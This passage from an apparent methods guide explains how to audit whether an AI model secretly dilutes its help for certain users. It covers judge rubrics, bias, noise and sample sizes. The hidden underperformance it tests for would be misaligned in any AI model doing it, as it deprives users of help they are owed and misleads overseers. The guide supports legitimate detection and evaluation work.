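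Other studies support yes-or-no items, with some reservations. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the CheckEval study found that splitting criteria into yes-or-no items raised agreement between judges by an average of 0.45 across twelve models. The review cautions that this is raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Chance agreement can be high when help is only mildly diluted, because the response still meets most items. Two judges who each answer "yes" to 90% of items at random will agree 82% of the time. Auditors should therefore report agreement corrected for chance.

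High average agreement can also come from easy items. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) applied a reporting checklist to medical studies and found 85% agreement overall, mainly because of items about presentation and context. The two language models largely agreed with each other on the handling of missing data, but not with the junior human reviewers. A second model therefore cannot replace a person who checks a sample of the judge's verdicts item by item.

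The least favourable evidence for checklists comes from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), which tested six ways of generating them with eight judges. When the judges compared two answers, using no checklist gave the worst results for six of the eight. Using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and method. When the judges scored single answers, this selective use brought no significant gain in any combination, and no method of generating checklists was best throughout. Most of the judges were small and all are now old, but the study is a good reason to try a checklist on planted pairs before relying on it.

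### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist can record only the losses that its author foresaw. If a worker process in the data-loading script crashes, the corrected code might wait forever, and a full answer would mention this, but none of the ten items covers it. A checklist also misses poor judgement spread through an answer. An answer could meet every item but recommend an elaborate rewrite first, leave the two-line fix until the end and explain the harmless parts of the script at length.

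Checking for expected content also draws attention away from content that shouldn't be there. The design by Fox and colleagues that checked about 62 facts was the best of those above at finding omissions, but it recognised notes with added or altered content only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge. An assistant that gives subtly wrong advice alongside all the expected points would do well on the checklist. *A rubric landscape* mentions a related result from another benchmark, where models covered over two thirds of the expert-written items, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on the task itself.

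An auditor who scores answers with a checklist should also collect an overall comparison of the two answers, in a separate call that doesn't include the checklist. When the two measures disagree, reading the answers usually helps explain why. A gap that appears only in the overall comparison may come from an omission the checklist doesn't cover, or from tone or length. A gap that appears only in the checklist may be too small for the overall comparison to detect, or the test answers may make up for it elsewhere. The auditor also has to name the main measure in advance, because claiming dilution when either of two independent tests passes the usual 5% threshold raises the risk of a false alarm to nearly 10%.

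### Judge models, score options and wording

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) built 60 judges by combining ten current models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the correct answer provided. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the type of error varied far more. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor this share.

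Leniency matters in an audit because it shrinks the gap. Suppose a judge wrongly ticks a share f of the unmet items and wrongly rejects a share g of the met ones. Then:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − f − g)

With f = 30% and g = 5%, the judge records the example's true difference of 2 items as 1.3. A stricter judge with f = 5% and g = 10% records 1.7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts because longer ones did not improve accuracy, but their judges could compare each answer with a known solution. Without one, the judge has to rely on the checklist. As with the strict prompts discussed earlier, the auditor has to measure both error rates on planted pairs.

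The choice of model had the largest effect. On 47 ambiguous answers, defined as those on which fewer than 90% of the judges agreed, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for prompt length and 13.5% for reasoning effort. Selecting answers this way raises the disagreement rates, and the high accuracy is partly circular because the judges' own consensus supplied most of the correct verdicts. Still, the answers in a paired audit are often close, so the ambiguous cases are probably the better guide. An auditor should use two or three models from different developers and publish each result as well as the average.

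The order of score options is a smaller source of error. A rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5 works like a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rotated the five descriptions so that a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first position 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Telling the judges to ignore the order changed nothing, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

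The order of the score options may also affect yes-or-no items, which *AutoChecklist* recommends partly because they avoid the position bias of pairwise comparisons. The order effect was larger with two score options than with three for five of the six judges, and equal for the sixth. Changing the order of the criteria also moved one judge's average score on a criterion by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The remedy is to shuffle both orders and use the same shuffle for the two answers in a pair. Using three different orders gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten gave, while repeating one order ten times gave 8% of it.

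Separate criteria don't guarantee separate judgements either. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges rated answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five ratings carried little more information than one. Part of this correlation may be real, since a model that is more often correct is probably also more complete. The five ratings also left some of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained, from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, so the verdicts also depended on something outside the rubric, or on chance.

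The study used old judges and only one benchmark, but it shows why a lower "completeness" score is weak evidence that steps are missing. Rating each criterion in its own call changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models. Judges probably score concrete items more separately than broad qualities, and an auditor can test this with planted pairs. If the auditor deletes only the memory figure and the judge also stops ticking the diagnosis item, the judge isn't scoring the items separately.

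Finally, the wording of the instructions affects the verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions intended to mean the same thing. For instance, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The table shows how much rewording reduced agreement, after subtracting the judges' disagreement with themselves when an identical prompt is repeated (the next section explains this correction).

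| Task | Agreement lost through rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| The same ratings, reduced to high or low | 7.4 |
| Marking a statement as true or false | 5.7 |
| Choosing the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

Reducing the ratings to two levels removed 59% of the effect, which is a reason to prefer yes-or-no items to scales. The losses for the last two tasks are less certain, because Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that they exceeded 2 points, the threshold for practical importance, after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer. No independent person or model confirmed that the paired instructions mean the same thing, and none of the judges came from OpenAI. The group had also withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one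 instruction reversed the meaning of the answer, which inflated the disagreement for every judge. An auditor can guard against such mistakes by running two wordings on the planted pairs and inspecting every item where the verdicts differ.

### Fixing the rubric and hiding the condition

All these choices give an auditor room to find a gap that isn't there. If no gap exists, someone who tries five wordings and reports the most striking result would have a 23% chance of passing the 5% threshold if the five results were independent (1 − 0.95⁵). The results come from the same answers, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. The auditor should therefore settle the items, weights, wording, judge models and main measure on trial questions, discard those questions, and publish a dated copy of the rubric before collecting the real answers. If an item later turns out to be faulty, the auditor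 should drop it for both conditions and report the result with and without it.

The rubric must not reveal the condition either. The auditor should write the items from the neutral version of the question, without the user's purpose, and apply the same list to both answers. An item such as "does not hold back help from AI developers" would tell the judge what the auditor suspects. Condition labels should be hidden from the judge even when it uses a checklist, because the formula above holds only if error rates are the same in both conditions. Suppose two answers each meet 8 of the 10 items and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the met items in both. If it ticks 30% of the unmet items for the control answer but only 5% for the answer it believes to be diluted, the expected totals are 8.2 and 7.7, a gap of half an item between equally good answers.

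## Random variation in the answers and in the verdicts

An auditor who repeats an audit will get a slightly different win rate, even with a fair judge and a fixed rubric. The new run may use different questions, the assistant will write new answers, and the judge may give a different verdict on the same two answers. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the result.

To compare these effects, the auditor can score each verdict 1 if the judge prefers the control answer, −1 if it prefers the test answer and 0 for a tie. The average score is the mean gap. The win rate is one half plus half the mean gap, so a mean gap of 0.10 is a win rate of 55%. (The Bradley-Terry gap for the same win rate is 0.2, because that scale uses log-odds.)

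### The variance of the mean gap

Suppose the audit has N questions, collects K answer pairs for each question and makes R judge calls on each pair. Then:

variance of the mean gap = Vq/N + Va/(NK) + Vj/(NKR)

Vq measures how much the true gap varies between questions. Va measures how much the expected verdict varies when the assistant answers the same two prompts again, and Vj measures how much the verdict varies when the judge sees the same two answers again. The audit draws N questions, K answer pairs per question and R verdicts per pair, so the variance of the estimated gap is Vq/N + Va/(NK) + Vj/(NKR). The standard error is the square root of this sum.

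The invented values Vq = 0.04, Va = 0.30 and Vj = 0.20 add up to 0.54, which is roughly the variance of a judge's scores if it names a winner in 54% of comparisons and calls the rest ties.

| Questions (N) | Answer pairs per question (K) | Judge calls per pair (R) | Answers to collect | Judge calls in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 200 | 0.052 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.044 |
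| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.023 |

Judging every pair of answers five times lowers the standard error by only 16%. Even unlimited judge calls would leave it at 0.041, because the audit would still depend on one pair of answers per question. Using the same 1,000 calls to judge fresh answers to the same questions halves the original standard error. A mean gap of 0.10 is 1.9 standard errors from zero when each pair is judged once, 2.3 when each is judged five times, and 3.8 when the extra calls go to fresh answers. New questions lower the standard error slightly more, but someone has to write and match them.

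Repeated verdicts on one pair of answers are not independent, and neither are the two verdicts of an order swap. If the auditor treats the repeated verdicts as independent in the second design, the standard error comes out at 0.023, about half its real size. The safe method is to average all the scores for each question, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide it by the square root of 200. This accounts for all three kinds of noise without estimating each one separately.

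### How large each part is in practice

Microsoft researchers Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured answer noise and judge noise in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, which tests assistants on questions about office documents. They collected three rounds of answers to 120 expert questions from each of three assistants, and had a panel of three LLM judges grade every round three times. An assistant's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between rounds of answers, and 0.15 to 0.18 points between gradings of the same answers. Answer noise was therefore 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as judge noise, or roughly 3 to 10 times as large in variance. Shaik and colleagues conclude that fresh answers are a better use of the budget than repeated grading. However, three rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and their judges had an easier job than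 an auditor's judges, since they only checked whether an answer stated a given fact.

The choice of questions usually adds less random variation than the answers do, provided that the comparison is paired. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so much of the difference between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on questions with checkable answers. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance test if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers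 lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A paired audit compares an assistant with itself, so Vq should be even smaller if the dilution is uniform, but it may not be if a classifier triggers the dilution. In the first section's example, the control answer wins 90% of the time on one question in ten and 50% of the time on the rest. The expected score is then 0.8 on the first group and 0 on the rest, which gives a Vq of 0.058. Extra answers to the same questions don't reduce this part of the variance, so an auditor who suspects a classifier should spend more of the budget on new questions.

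Researchers usually measure the judge's own noise by its flip rate, which they define in different ways. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The flip rate in that study is the share of verdicts that differ from the majority verdict on the same pair, and it averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because most of the instability came from a minority of pairs. One pair reached 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also call a tie. The order of the answers was random, so part of the 13.6% may be position bias.

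*Pinned and Still Unstable* measures the flip rate, which is how often two runs disagree. This is higher than the share of verdicts that go against the majority. If 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair go against the majority and none are ties, two runs disagree 23.5% of the time. The study fixed the model version, set the temperature to 0 and judged each comparison ten times. Flip rates still ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The suspected cause is that cloud services process many requests together, which can change the rounding in a model's calculations, but the study didn't test this.

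A flip rate of this second kind can be converted into Vj. If two runs disagree with probability f, Vj is 2f when every disagreement is a full reversal and f/2 when every disagreement is between a winner and a tie. The invented value of 0.20 therefore corresponds to reversals in 10% of repeated comparisons, the upper end of that range. Verdicts on close pairs flip more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall flip rate of 4.9% on the benchmark Arena-Hard, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. If most pairs in an audit are that close, Vj could be several times the invented value.

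These flips affect an average less than a single verdict. Gemini's rankings kept the same leading models in all ten runs, and the choice of prompts limited their precision more than the judge did. In Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, a judge scored answers written to flatter the user to seven different degrees. The rank correlation between its scores and the intended degree stayed at about 0.88 across three temperatures, while the variance of its scores on individual answers grew roughly tenfold. Those answers were written to differ, so the result is little help in estimating the smallest gap a judge can detect despite such noise. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needs 11 calls on average to match the 50-call verdict with 95% probability. An auditor measuring an average doesn't need to settle every pair and can leave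 such repeated calls to people who rely on individual verdicts.

### When repeated verdicts are worth buying

For a given number of judge calls, judging fresh answers never gives a larger standard error than judging the same answers again. Repeating verdicts is better when fresh answers would barely lower the standard error, cost much more or are unavailable.

Repeated answers to the same question add little if they hardly vary in quality. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer 80 conversational questions ten times each and score all the answers from 1 to 10. The variance in scores between answers to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and 0.000 for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers infer that stronger models produce more deterministic output.

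This is hard to reconcile with the office benchmark, where the answers of three strong assistants varied more than the judges' gradings. The most likely explanation is the difference in scale. The office judges checked about 45 facts per question, whereas a single score near the top of a 10-point scale may not change when an answer loses a fact or two. An audit for small gaps needs the finer measure, so it will probably also detect random variation in the answers. If Va were 0.02 and the other invented values were unchanged, five fresh answer pairs per question would give a standard error of 0.020. Five repeated verdicts on one pair would give 0.022 and require a fifth as many answers.

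Cost can also favour repetition. If an answer pair costs a and a judge call costs j, then for a fixed set of questions the best number of calls per pair is approximately:

R = √[(Vj/Va) × (a/j)]

With the invented values, a second judge call is worthwhile only if an answer pair costs more than three times as much as a judge call. Short answers often don't cost that much. For a programming agent that works for an hour on each task, an answer pair might cost 50 times as much, and the best R is then about 6. Before repeating judge calls on the same pair, the auditor can compare each control answer with several test answers to the same question, which takes the same number of calls and averages out some of the luck in how the answers were matched.

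Auditors sometimes cannot collect new answers. After Anthropic withdrew the silent Fable 5 safeguard, anyone who had saved answers produced under it could still have them judged again, but nobody outside the company could collect more.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes giving more of the repeated calls to the answers whose scores vary most. Suppose the judge's scores don't vary on half the pairs and have a variance of 0.40 on the other half. Two calls on every pair reduce the average judge variance from 0.20 to 0.10, while one call on the steady pairs and three on the others, the same total, reduce it to 0.067. Every pair must still count equally in the mean gap. The rule for adding calls also must not depend on which side is ahead, since an auditor who asks again only when the test answer wins will create a gap.

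A small pilot shows which case applies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends one before any large evaluation. For a paired audit, 40 questions with two answer pairs each and two judge calls per pair are enough to separate the three parts:

1. **Judge noise.** Take half the squared difference between the two verdicts on each pair and average over all pairs. The result estimates Vj.
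2. **Answer noise.** Average the two verdicts on each pair. Half the squared difference between a question's two averages, again averaged over questions, estimates Va + Vj/2.
3. **Question noise.** Average all four verdicts for each question. The variance of these 40 averages estimates Vq + Va/2 + Vj/4.

With the invented values, the three results would be close to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.24, and subtraction recovers Va = 0.30 and Vq = 0.04. The estimate of Vq is the least reliable, because a variance of 0.24 from 40 questions has a standard error of about 0.05. The pilot therefore couldn't distinguish a Vq of 0.04 from zero, but it would still show that judge noise is too small to justify many repeated calls.

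### The assistant's temperature

The auditor should sample the assistant as its users do, with the product's own temperature, hidden instructions and tools. Shaik and colleagues collected answers through the public chat websites for this reason. A programming interface reaches the same model without some of the surrounding software, and dilution could come from that software. When the users are developers, they use the programming interface with its default settings, so the auditor should too.

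Setting the temperature to 0 to remove answer noise changes what the audit measures, and the result may not reflect the help that users get. Wang points out that averaging over many answers leaves the expected score unchanged, whereas lowering the temperature can shift it. Suppose an assistant includes a useful warning in 90% of its control answers and 60% of its test answers. At temperature 0 it writes the most likely continuation each time, so if the warning depends on a single choice of words, it appears in every answer in both conditions and the 30-point difference disappears. If the shares were 55% and 45%, the warning would appear in every control answer and no test answer, and the difference would grow from 10 points to 100.

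### The judge's temperature

Users don't see the judge's verdicts, so the auditor can choose the judge's temperature. Zero is a common choice because it makes verdicts more repeatable. In Yagubyan's study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that lowering a judge's temperature made its verdicts more repeatable but more dependent on the wording of its instructions. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings, in both orders and four times each. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, call variation, the probability that two calls with the same wording and order disagree, fell from 0.354 to 0.006. Dependence on wording, which measures how far the verdicts under each wording lie from the average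 over all wordings, rose from 0.011 to 0.054. If there were no ties, a typical rewording would move the share of verdicts for one answer by 16 percentage points at temperature 0, compared with 7.5 at temperature 1.

At temperature 1, a judge might choose answer A 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under another. Lowering the temperature to 0 would make it always choose A under the first wording and never under the second. The average across the two wordings would still be 50%, but an auditor who used only one would get the same verdict every time and couldn't tell that it depended on the wording.

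The increase in wording dependence also appeared on 320 new pairs and with 24 new wordings. It was much smaller for a second judge, Gemma4-31B, whose verdicts had varied little to begin with. A judge's verdicts can vary more without becoming less accurate. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma reason before answering, its verdicts varied more, but its estimated error fell.

Lowering the temperature to 0 also strengthened Qwen's position bias. The variation due to answer order rose from 0.055 to 0.178. Each vote combined four calls, one for each of two wordings in each answer order. The share of evenly split votes rose from 19% to 39%, and at temperature 0 nearly all of these splits arose because Qwen chose whichever answer came first in all four calls.

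The effect of cooling on accuracy then depends on the rule for split votes. When a split vote counts as no decision, which scores as a failure, cooling lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.88 percentage points. When a fair coin settles split votes, cooling raised accuracy by 7.97 points. The sample is too small to distinguish either change reliably from zero, but the 9.84-point difference between them is reliably different from zero (interval 1.7 to 18.0). The half-win rule that the section on position bias recommends for unresolved pairs has the same expected value as the coin.

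That rule doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. Suppose cooling divides the log-odds of a verdict by the temperature, and a judge has a position effect of 1 and a quality gap of 0.2 on every pair, both in log-odds at temperature 1. The balanced win rate is 53.9% at temperature 1. It falls to 51.6% at temperature 0.25 and to almost exactly 50% at 0.1, because the judge then chooses the first answer nearly every time. The quality gap varies across real pairs, so the loss would be less complete, but a low-temperature, position-biased judge performs worst when the gap is small and uniform.

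For a paired audit, temperature 0 is therefore a poor default. Random flips between calls average out over hundreds of pairs, but dependence on a single wording remains however many pairs the audit has. Lowering the temperature can still improve a judge, and it raised Qwen's accuracy by about 3 points under the coin rule across 240 of the new pairs. Auditors should choose the temperature by testing the judge on the planted and null pairs, at the same temperature it will have in the audit.

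### Wording and the choice of judge

If the whole audit uses one wording, every verdict shares the effect of that wording. The variance formula then needs a fourth term, Vw/W, where W is the number of wordings and Vw is the variance of the mean gap from one wording to another. Suppose rewording typically moves the mean gap by 0.03 (Vw = 0.0009). With one wording, the new term raises the standard error of the design with 200 questions and five answer pairs from 0.026 to 0.040. Using ten times as many questions would lower it to 0.031. Splitting the original calls among four wordings would lower it to 0.030.

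In Messing's simulations of evaluations that leave such terms out, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one judge and one wording. In two real applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

In one of these, three judges decided whether answers to 36 risky prompts were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. The average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. Using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error but took nine times as many judgments as a single pass. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats of everything, took 120 times as many and improved the result by only another 5%.

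Differences between judges should affect a paired audit less. If one judge is stricter than another, it is stricter about both answers, and the difference cancels. Length bias and similar preferences don't cancel, so more than one judge is still worthwhile. Zhu and colleagues propose a rotation that uses several judges but needs no more verdicts than a single judge would. The auditor shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in turn. The judge assigned to a question must see both answers to it.

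The auditor can estimate the effect of wording by having the same pairs judged under two or more wordings, but also has to repeat the identical prompt to measure the judge's ordinary noise and subtract it. In Yagubyan's study, a reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those verdicts could have changed with the old wording too, because the majority of 20 calls on a close pair is partly luck. If a judge gives the same verdict 90% of the time when the prompt is repeated and 85% of the time when it is reworded, the rewording lowers agreement by 5 points, not 15. The *JudgeSense* figures in the section on rubrics are differences of this kind.

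Without the correction, Feng and colleagues would have missed their main result. The uncorrected measure of wording dependence was 0.055 at both temperatures, because random variation between calls inflated it at temperature 1 by almost exactly the difference in real dependence between the two temperatures. In a control experiment, the researchers labelled identical prompts as different wordings, so the true dependence was zero. With two calls per prompt, the uncorrected measure was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005.

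### More precise without being more correct

Repeated calls can't remove position bias or a judge's other systematic errors, which can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Repeated scores of one essay by the same judge had a standard deviation of about 43 points, but the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

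Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation but leaves bias in place. In Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The average of 100 scores of a typical essay from a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a standard error of about 4 points but still lie some 189 points below the human mark. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either, since no judge's average moved by more than 9 points between temperature 0 and 0.7. The human marks came from online practice platforms and may themselves be wrong, but repetition would not bring the two judges closer to each other. On four sets of English essays with two trained raters each, averages of three scores were consistent, yet the best judge came closer to the human scores than a second human did on only one set.

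A judge's harshness cancels out in a paired audit, but some other errors don't. On two of the four English sets, the judges gave good essays less extra credit than the human raters did. A judge that does this understates the gap between a full answer and a diluted one, and repeated scores converge on the understated gap. Repeated votes from one model also share errors, as the majority votes on answers of different length showed.

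Comparing judges with a trusted standard does reduce their bias. Correcting each judge by its average error on ten human-marked essays lowered the typical error on other essays from 191 to 167 points, and using 100 marked essays lowered it to 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which a single correction can't remove. In a paired audit, the null and planted pairs serve as the standard, and part of the budget for repeated calls is better spent on them.

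Changes of model version need the same check. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, and the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points. With single-answer scoring, an auditor who graded the test answers before such an update and the control answers after it could mistake the change of judge for a difference in the assistant, or miss a real difference. Both answers in a pair should therefore be graded in the same session. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes with at least 86% probability, while the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

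## How many prompts an audit needs

An audit with too few prompts will usually miss a small gap, and its result will then look the same as one from an assistant that treats everyone alike. The auditor therefore has to calculate the number of prompts in advance. This requires choosing the smallest gap worth finding, the acceptable risk of a false alarm (usually 5%) and the statistical power, which is the probability of detecting that gap if it exists (usually 80%).

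### From a win rate to a number of pairs

Suppose all pairs are independent and the judge picks a winner in each. If there is no gap, the observed win rate over n pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate flags a gap when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

If the true win rate is p, the observed rate scatters around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To cross the alarm line 80% of the time, p has to be 0.84 of these standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives:

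p − 0.5 = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))] / √n

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For a win rate of 60%, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.41)², or 1.94, and the denominator is 0.01, so the audit needs 194 pairs.

| True win rate | Gap | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 29 | 38 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,904 | 6,563 |

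For small gaps, n is roughly 2 divided by the square of the win rate's distance from one half, so halving that distance quadruples the number of pairs needed. If the budget fixes n, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest gap the audit would detect with the stated power. With 80% power, the minimum detectable win rate is about 64% for 100 pairs, 57% for 400 and 54.4% for 1,000.

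An auditor who only wants to know whether the test answers are worse can use a one-sided test, which lowers the number of prompts needed from 783 to 617. The auditor has to choose this test before seeing any results, and then can't count a gap in the other direction as a finding.

### Checklist totals and grades

A win rate records only which answer was better. If the judge grades each answer or fills in a checklist, the auditor can test the average difference in scores instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the sample size for this case:

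n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions and δ is the smallest difference worth finding, in score points. The term ω² is the variance of the true difference from question to question. Both σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the score varies when the assistant answers the same prompt again, including the judge's noise, which was estimated separately in the previous section. The numbers of answers per prompt are K_A and K_B. The first factor is 7.85.

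Suppose an auditor using the ten-item checklist from the section on rubrics wants to detect an average loss of 0.3 items. If ω² is 0.25 and each σ² is 1, the auditor needs 7.85 × 2.25 / 0.09, or about 197 prompts, with one answer per prompt in each condition. With five answers per prompt in each condition, the auditor needs only 57 prompts, but the total number of answers rises from 394 to 570.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969 questions if ω² is 1/9 and there is no answer noise. Miller gets 1/9 by assuming evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but those assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. This error doesn't affect the formula. In a second example, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2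 to 7.5 points.

The same formula covers win rates with ties. In the previous section's example, the scores have a total variance of 0.54, so detecting a mean gap of 0.10 (a win rate of 55%) takes 7.85 × 0.54 / 0.01, or 424 pairs. This is fewer than the 783 pairs needed without ties, because ties reduce the variance.

All of these numbers assume independent questions. If the auditor writes 160 questions and makes five variants of each, the 800 pairs contain less information than 800 separate questions would. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error about three times as large, which is like having a ninth of the questions. When planning, the auditor can multiply the number of pairs by

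1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of variants per question and r is the correlation between the differences within a group. With five variants and a correlation of 0.1, 783 becomes 1,096.

The choice of statistical method also matters in small audits. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to test many methods on samples of fewer than 100 items. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting. For comparing two conditions, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for scores and a variant of McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results.

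### Pass-or-fail results

Some checklist items, such as whether the corrected code runs, are important enough to test on their own. For these items, McNemar's test (1947) uses only the pairs in which one answer passes and the other fails, and checks whether the control answer passed in more than half of them.

Suppose 80% of control answers pass and 75% of test answers do. If the outcomes differ in 25% of pairs, the control answer alone passes in 15% and the test answer alone in 10%. The control answer therefore wins 60% of the pairs that count, which requires 194 such pairs, or 776 in all. A direct formula gives nearly the same number:

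n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

If 25% of pairs have different outcomes (d = 0.25) and the pass rates differ by 5 points (δ = 0.05), the audit needs 778 pairs (n). If only 9% of pairs had different outcomes, detecting the same 5-point loss would require just 275 pairs, because fewer random reversals would obscure it.

The choice of test depends on the rubric. The win-rate formula applies to an overall preference, Miller's formula to a grade or checklist total, and McNemar's test to a single yes-or-no item. A checklist total can be reduced to a winner and a loser, but this loses the size of the difference.

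### A shortcut that halves the number

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an easy mistake in planning a pass-or-fail comparison. Suppose the pass rates are 65% and 60%, and outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.3. Someone who only has a sample-size calculator for unpaired data may enter the two rates, get 736, and multiply by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing. The result is 515 pairs, but the correct number is 1,028.

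The 736 is the number needed to compare one uncertain rate with a fixed value. A comparison of two uncertain rates has about twice the variance, so the calculation should start from about 1,470. An auditor who collects 515 pairs has a power of about 51% instead of the intended 80%. Kotawala lists a textbook formula and two popular programs, G*Power and R's *pwr* package, as sources of the lower figure. Conventions can vary with the version and the settings, so it is safest to enter 65% and 60% and see which number comes back. Kotawala's abstract calls the shortcut widely used, but the paper doesn't establish that published evaluations of language models contain it. (Kotawala also describes Miller's formula as unpaired, though the version above is for paired scores.)

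A similar error can occur with win rates. Entering 55% and 45% into a sample-size calculation as the results of two independent groups gives about 390 prompts, half of the correct 783. The two shares are not independent because they come from the same verdicts, where every win for the control answer is a loss for the test answer.

To check the correct formula on real data, Kotawala drew samples of the recommended size from three comparisons of language models. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. Of 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, 11 had too few questions to reliably detect the displayed difference, including all seven where the models were within 2 points of each other.

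One of those seven shows why a barely significant result needs repeating. Two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 4.9% of the time. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect such a difference with 80% power. Even if the true difference is 0.46 points, a new test of the same size would reach significance only about half the time.

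### Detecting a degraded model

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) examines whether compressing a language model to make it cheaper to run also makes it slightly worse, a problem much like an auditor's. The Amazon researchers gave the original and compressed models the same questions and applied a one-sided McNemar test to the individual results. In a typical case, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large, so the test would need about five times as many questions.

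The researchers reran one model at temperature 0 using the same command, with different software and on different hardware. Rounding errors changed 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores between right and wrong. These changes favoured neither side, and the test correctly did not flag the model. Counting changed results without looking at their direction would be a poor way to detect dilution.
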